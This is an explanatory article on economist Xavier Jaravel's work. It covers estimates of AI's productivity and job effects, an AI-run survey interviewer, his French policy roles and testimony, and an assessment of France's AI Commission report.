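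Their second method used a formula by Daron Acemoglu, one of the three economists who wrote the robot study, which builds up the total productivity gain from the tasks that AI can take over. Acemoglu's estimate was 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel chose different values from the research literature and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24, with a median of 0.68. After ten years, 0.68 points a year would make productivity about 7% higher than otherwise, compared with 0.7% for 0.07 points. This tenfold difference from the same formula suggests that the inputs are still very uncertain.

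The article describes the median as a lower bound because it excludes AI's potential to automate research and produce new ideas. But the median also excludes obstacles that would reduce growth, such as weak competition among AI suppliers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

On jobs, the three economists relied on their French study. They concluded that the main threat to workers is people at other firms that use AI, rather than AI itself. They argued that if France slowed adoption, its firms would lose business to foreign ones and employment would suffer. They had found a similar effect for machinery but had not measured it for AI. Many of the affected jobs are also in services that face little foreign competition, and the manufacturing industries sheltered from such competition showed no clear gain.

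They did not expect the benefits to spread without help. Because large and productive firms were the main adopters, they called for stronger competition policy and better access to data and computing power for smaller firms. For workers, they recommended broader access to good education, training programmes and help finding new jobs.

Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel revised *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity* in October 2025. The new opening describes falling job openings in the United States, fears for new graduates in office jobs, and a US Senate committee report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The three economists replied that the situation was "not nearly as dire" as such accounts suggest.

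The rest is almost identical, including all the growth estimates, the results on jobs and the policy advice. They added no new evidence on employment, so they responded to fears about the generative AI of 2025 with data on firms that had adopted older systems by 2020. Their study grouped workers by occupation rather than age, and it offers little guidance on whether firms are hiring fewer graduates.

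### An AI interviewer

Jaravel has also built an AI tool for researchers with his LSE colleague Friedrich Geiecke. Long interviews let people explain their reasons in their own words, but they take a lot of skilled labour, so most large surveys use fixed questions or blank text boxes. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) had a language model conduct the interviews by text chat, so thousands can run within hours. They published the code for others to use.

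The tool uses a single model with written instructions based on good practice in sociology. It asks open questions, follows up without steering the answers, and requests concrete examples. A researcher can change the topic without rewriting the rest of the instructions.

Geiecke and Jaravel had trained sociologists read transcripts of the AI tool's interviews. The sociologists rated them as comparable to what an average human expert could have achieved in the same text chat. Because that expert was hypothetical, Geiecke and Jaravel also had sociologists conduct real interviews, which a separate team graded alongside the AI's. The AI's interviews scored nearly as well as the human experts'.

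In one test, the AI tool interviewed 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning. They wrote 142% more words than people who answered in blank text boxes. They mentioned pets as often as religion and spirituality, though the researchers might not have thought to include pets in a list of fixed answers. The tool also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some said they preferred an AI because it would not judge them.

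Longer answers are not necessarily more informative, but the sociologists also judged that the interviews gave a deeper understanding than the text boxes. Cuevas and colleagues had less success in a 2025 study that Geiecke and Jaravel cite. They compared an AI interviewer with one that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. People were more satisfied with the AI, but their answers were no richer.

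## What has he done in French economic policy, and was he on the AI Commission?

Jaravel was not on France's AI Commission, which the government set up in September 2023 to propose an AI strategy, though two of his regular co-authors were. He has worked on French policy through the finance ministry's inspectorate, the committee that evaluated the post-pandemic recovery plan, the CAE and a Franco-German council of economists. These bodies investigate, evaluate and advise, but ministers and parliament make the decisions.

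### The finance inspectorate and the recovery plan

During his secondment from the LSE, Jaravel worked at the General Inspectorate of Finance (Inspection générale des finances), a corps of senior officials who audit public bodies and examine policies for ministers. Its inspectors can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

He then chaired the committee evaluating France Relance, the €100 billion plan the government launched in 2020 to revive the economy after the first Covid lockdown. In April 2025, he summarised the committee's findings under oath before a parliamentary inquiry into what was holding back French industry (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Xavier Jaravel*, 2025). The committee had found no obvious problem in how the state allocated the money. Ministries had kept to the planned budgets and committed the funds fairly quickly.

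It was much harder to find out whether the money had changed anything. A subsidy is partly wasted if it pays firms for what they would have done anyway, which French economists call an *effet d'aubaine*, or windfall effect. Suppose the state pays 100 firms €1,000 each to take on an apprentice, and 60 of them would have done so without the money. The state has then spent €100,000 to create 40 apprenticeships, or €2,500 for each one.

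The committee could separate windfalls from real effects for only some parts of the €100 billion plan. In those parts, subsidies for apprenticeships and some of those for the energy transition had substantial effects on jobs or emissions at fairly low cost. These results are little guide to the rest of the plan.

Jaravel also criticised some support for lasting too long, such as help for the long-term unemployed when employers were short of workers. Later in the hearing, he said that economists often link the fall in French productivity since 2020 to apprenticeships, the recovery plan and support for struggling firms. Apprentices produce less than experienced staff, so a scheme that creates many apprenticeships can raise employment while lowering output per worker.

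The plan may also prove more expensive for France than it looked. Jaravel recalled that France was due to receive about €40 billion from the European Union under the plan and might have to repay about €60 billion if the EU found no new revenue of its own, but he promised to check both figures. He added that France would probably have suffered if Europe had let Italy or Spain collapse.

### The Council of Economic Analysis

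The CAE's formal task is to inform the government's economic choices by comparing different views and analyses. Besides Jaravel, it has 18 members, five correspondents and two ex officio members, from the Treasury and the statistics office Insee, according to the CAE's *Rapport d'activité 2024-2025*. The academics are unpaid and publish their work whether or not the government likes it. A small permanent staff helps them with data and drafting.

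The Prime Minister appointed Jaravel *président délégué* of the council by an order of 17 March 2025. "Chairman" is a better translation of the title than "deputy president", which causes some confusion by suggesting that he assists somebody else. No other economist presides over the council, and Jaravel signs the foreword to its activity report as president.

As chairman, he is not responsible for everything the council publishes. When it announced his appointment, the Conseil d'analyse économique (2025) stated that its Notes, the main series of policy papers, represent only their authors' views and not those of the council, its chairman or the Prime Minister.

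The council does influence policy, but slowly. Members of parliament and senators mentioned it 256 times in amendments, reports, questions and debates in 2024 and 2025. Alexandra Roulet, a CAE member who worked with Jaravel on the AI adoption study and once advised the French president, thinks its work is useful mainly in the medium or long term. A proposal may lead to nothing at first and come back years later, when politicians have a chance to act on it.

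Jaravel co-wrote several Notes before he became chairman. In 2021, he and Isabelle Méjean identified the products for which France depends on foreign suppliers. He has since argued that the state should intervene for those products rather than try to bring production back to France in general.

In a 2022 Note on education and productivity, he and his co-authors documented the decline of French pupils in international tests, relative to both other countries and earlier generations in France. They linked this decline to weaker innovation, slower adoption of new technology and shortages of skilled workers. The argument fits his research on who becomes an inventor, and he has repeated it more than any other in his policy work.

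In 2023, he co-wrote a Note on inflation. He returned to the subject at the 2025 hearing, where he cited work that the OFCE, a French economic research institute, had done for the recovery plan evaluation. The OFCE had found that the plan did not push up inflation, because the government was capping energy prices at the time. Instead, the support harmed the public finances because it was not targeted closely enough.

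### The Franco-German council

As head of the CAE, Jaravel co-chairs the Franco-German Council of Economic Experts, which France and Germany created under the 2019 Treaty of Aachen. The council has ten independent members and makes non-binding recommendations to both governments. The CAE's German counterpart is the German Council of Economic Experts.

The French and German economists issued ten joint statements in 2024 and 2025. In July 2024, when Camille Landais still chaired the CAE, they proposed ways to deepen European capital markets, partly to finance artificial intelligence and the green transition. They wanted a stronger European markets regulator, more public co-financing of venture capital, and EU-funded investment accounts for children. A later statement dealt with the American tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025.

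### Testimony on industry

Jaravel testified to the parliamentary inquiry earlier that same day, two weeks into his new post. He began by explaining that industry shrinks almost everywhere partly because people buy more services as they grow richer. Productivity also grows faster in factories than in services, so industrial goods become relatively cheap and take up less of people's spending. A country can resist this trend only by winning a larger share of world markets.

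He told the inquiry that France had lost industrial jobs at the same pace as comparable countries, and gave figures for industry's share of total employment:

| | 1995 | 2019 | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 | 38% |
| European Union | 18.9% | 13.6% | 5.3 | 28% |
| Germany | 21.1% | 17.1% | 4.0 | 19% |

France's industrial share fell by about as many percentage points as the EU's, but it started from a lower level, so France lost a considerably larger proportion of its share. His figures therefore support a gloomier reading than the one he gave.

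His most specific proposal was to change the research tax credit, which accounts for €7 billion of the roughly €10 billion France spends on innovation policy each year. Firms receive 30% of their research spending up to €100 million and 5% of anything above that. Evaluations consistently show that the credit does little to increase research at large groups. Jaravel suggested that, for spending above €100 million, these groups should receive 30% of any increase and nothing for the rest.

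If a group raises its research budget from €700 million to €750 million, its credit today rises from €60 million to €62.5 million, a gain of only €2.5 million. Under his proposal, the credit would rise from €30 million to €45 million. The state would pay less in total but six times as much for the increase. One risk is that firms would time their spending to produce increases.

He also wanted the state to learn from France 2030, a €50 billion programme for innovation and new industries. About 70% of the money goes through calls for projects, so researchers could compare the firms that won funding with those that applied and lost, which nobody had yet done. The state could then review its schemes every five years and move money to those that worked.

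For the longer term, he proposed spending about €500 million on workshops, mentoring and internships to interest young people in science and industry. He thought a target for the share of each generation going into science and engineering mattered more than a target for industry's share of GDP.

Alexandre Loubet, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Jaravel whether France Relance had served small manufacturers better than France 2030. Jaravel replied that he had no firm opinion because nobody had measured it. He said that the tax cuts and other support for business under President Macron's supply-side policy had been useful, but that the government had not funded or evaluated the policy well enough. He added that higher employment had not repaired the public finances as promised.

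### Public debt and the Zucman tax

In September 2025, Jaravel objected to making the "Zucman tax" the pillar of the French budget. The economist Gabriel Zucman had proposed that people with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, and expected the tax to raise about €20 billion.

A month later, Jaravel and seven co-authors published a CAE paper on stabilising the public debt. They estimated that France needed about €112 billion in savings or new revenue, including €27 billion in the first year. Even if Zucman's estimate is right, his tax would provide less than a fifth of the total, which is a good argument against relying on the tax alone, but not against having it. Jaravel and his co-authors listed 170 possible measures, worth about €108 billion in spending cuts, €111 billion in revenue and €45 billion in structural reforms, and left the choice to politicians.

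In July 2025, another CAE study, by Laurent Bach, Antoine Bozio and colleagues, concluded that the economic effects are limited when wealthy taxpayers leave France. This weakens a common objection to taxing the very rich. Jaravel was not a co-author.

### His views on AI policy, and the council's

Jaravel told the 2025 inquiry that France was behind other countries, especially the United States, in adopting AI and robots. He suggested that tax credits could help spread these technologies, but warned that they would be much harder to evaluate than credits for research. He preferred calls for projects.

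Loubet also asked whether Europe was regulating too much. Jaravel replied that some rules, such as those on social networks and AI, matter for upholding European values. He accepted that they affect Europe's ability to adopt AI and called the balance a political choice. His example of a benefit came from social networks. He did not say which rules he would keep or discuss the safety of advanced AI systems.

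The CAE has since gone further on adoption. On 17 September 2026, it recommended ambitious public support for spreading innovations, notably generative AI, according to Boursorama's *IA et productivité* (2026). The following month, ahead of the 2027 presidential election, all its members signed a single Note for the first time since 2014. The Note, *Une stratégie économique de ruptures pour la France*, proposed making the spread of digital technology and AI a public policy in its own right.

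They also proposed a "France 2040" programme for strategic innovation, more progressive taxes on very large inheritances and gifts, and an extra €4 billion a year for schools, which falling pupil numbers would free up. The emphasis on schools and innovation is close to Jaravel's own, but the Note is a collective position signed by economists with different priorities.

Recent evidence suggests that getting firms to start using AI may no longer be the main problem. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports the results of a Bank of France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Of the firms with at least 20 employees, 67% were already using generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way. Only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. The most common obstacle to further use, mentioned by 38% of firms,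 was a lack of things to use it for. A subsidy for adoption would do little for such firms, but advice on reorganising their work might help.

### The AI Commission

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) does not list Jaravel as a chair, member or rapporteur. Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the commission, which had 13 other members. Fifteen rapporteurs, including Simon Bunel, prepared its work. The commission delivered its report in March 2024, a year before Jaravel became chairman of the CAE.

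In its chapter on jobs, the Commission cited his study of French factories as evidence that automation can raise employment. The Commission then compared 321 French firms that had adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had not, and found that employment grew more in the first group.

In their 2025 study of AI adoption, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel made a very similar comparison over almost the same years, so the study's agreement with the Commission is not independent confirmation.

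The Commission concluded that AI could raise French GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion a year after ten years. It inferred this from the effects of past technologies. Its estimate of extra growth, 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, is the same as in Aghion and Bunel's 2024 paper. The lower figure is based on digital technology in the United States around 2000, and the higher one on electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

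The Commission expected the economy to grow by 1.35% a year without AI. Starting from about €2.7 trillion, GDP would then reach €3.09 trillion after ten years. Adding 0.8 points to annual growth would bring it to €3.34 trillion, and adding 1.3 points would bring it to €3.51 trillion, matching the Commission's range. The boost would end once all firms had adopted AI, unless AI also sped up the discovery of new ideas.

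The Commission expected AI to be generally good for overall employment in France, although some occupations would shrink. It estimated that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs and called for retraining and more bargaining between employers and workers over how firms use AI. Its full programme would have cost the state €5 billion a year for five years.

The Commission itself acknowledged a reason to doubt the growth forecast. People also expected great things of computers and the internet, yet growth in rich countries has slowed since the early 2000s. The Commission blamed weak competition policy, which had let companies such as Google and Amazon dominate whole sectors and discourage newcomers. But it also noted that the same companies have dominated AI from the start. By its own reasoning, the gains from AI could disappoint too unless governments enforce competition rules more strictly.

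The Commission can also be criticised because two of its members had a conflict of interest. Arthur Mensch ran the French AI company Mistral and Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and both companies stood to benefit from the report's recommendation to support open AI models. The Commission stated that its members served in a personal capacity and that it had worked independently of the government. That does not remove the conflict, though the other members included researchers and a trade unionist.

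The Commission's forecast for jobs now looks less secure than it did in 2024. The firms in the Bank of France survey expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Insee's *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026) reports that employment has already been falling in IT activities in both France and the United States. Neither finding refutes the forecast, since firms can misjudge their own hiring and jobs lost in IT may reappear elsewhere. But the Commission's evidence from French firms, like Jaravel's, predates the spread of generative AI.
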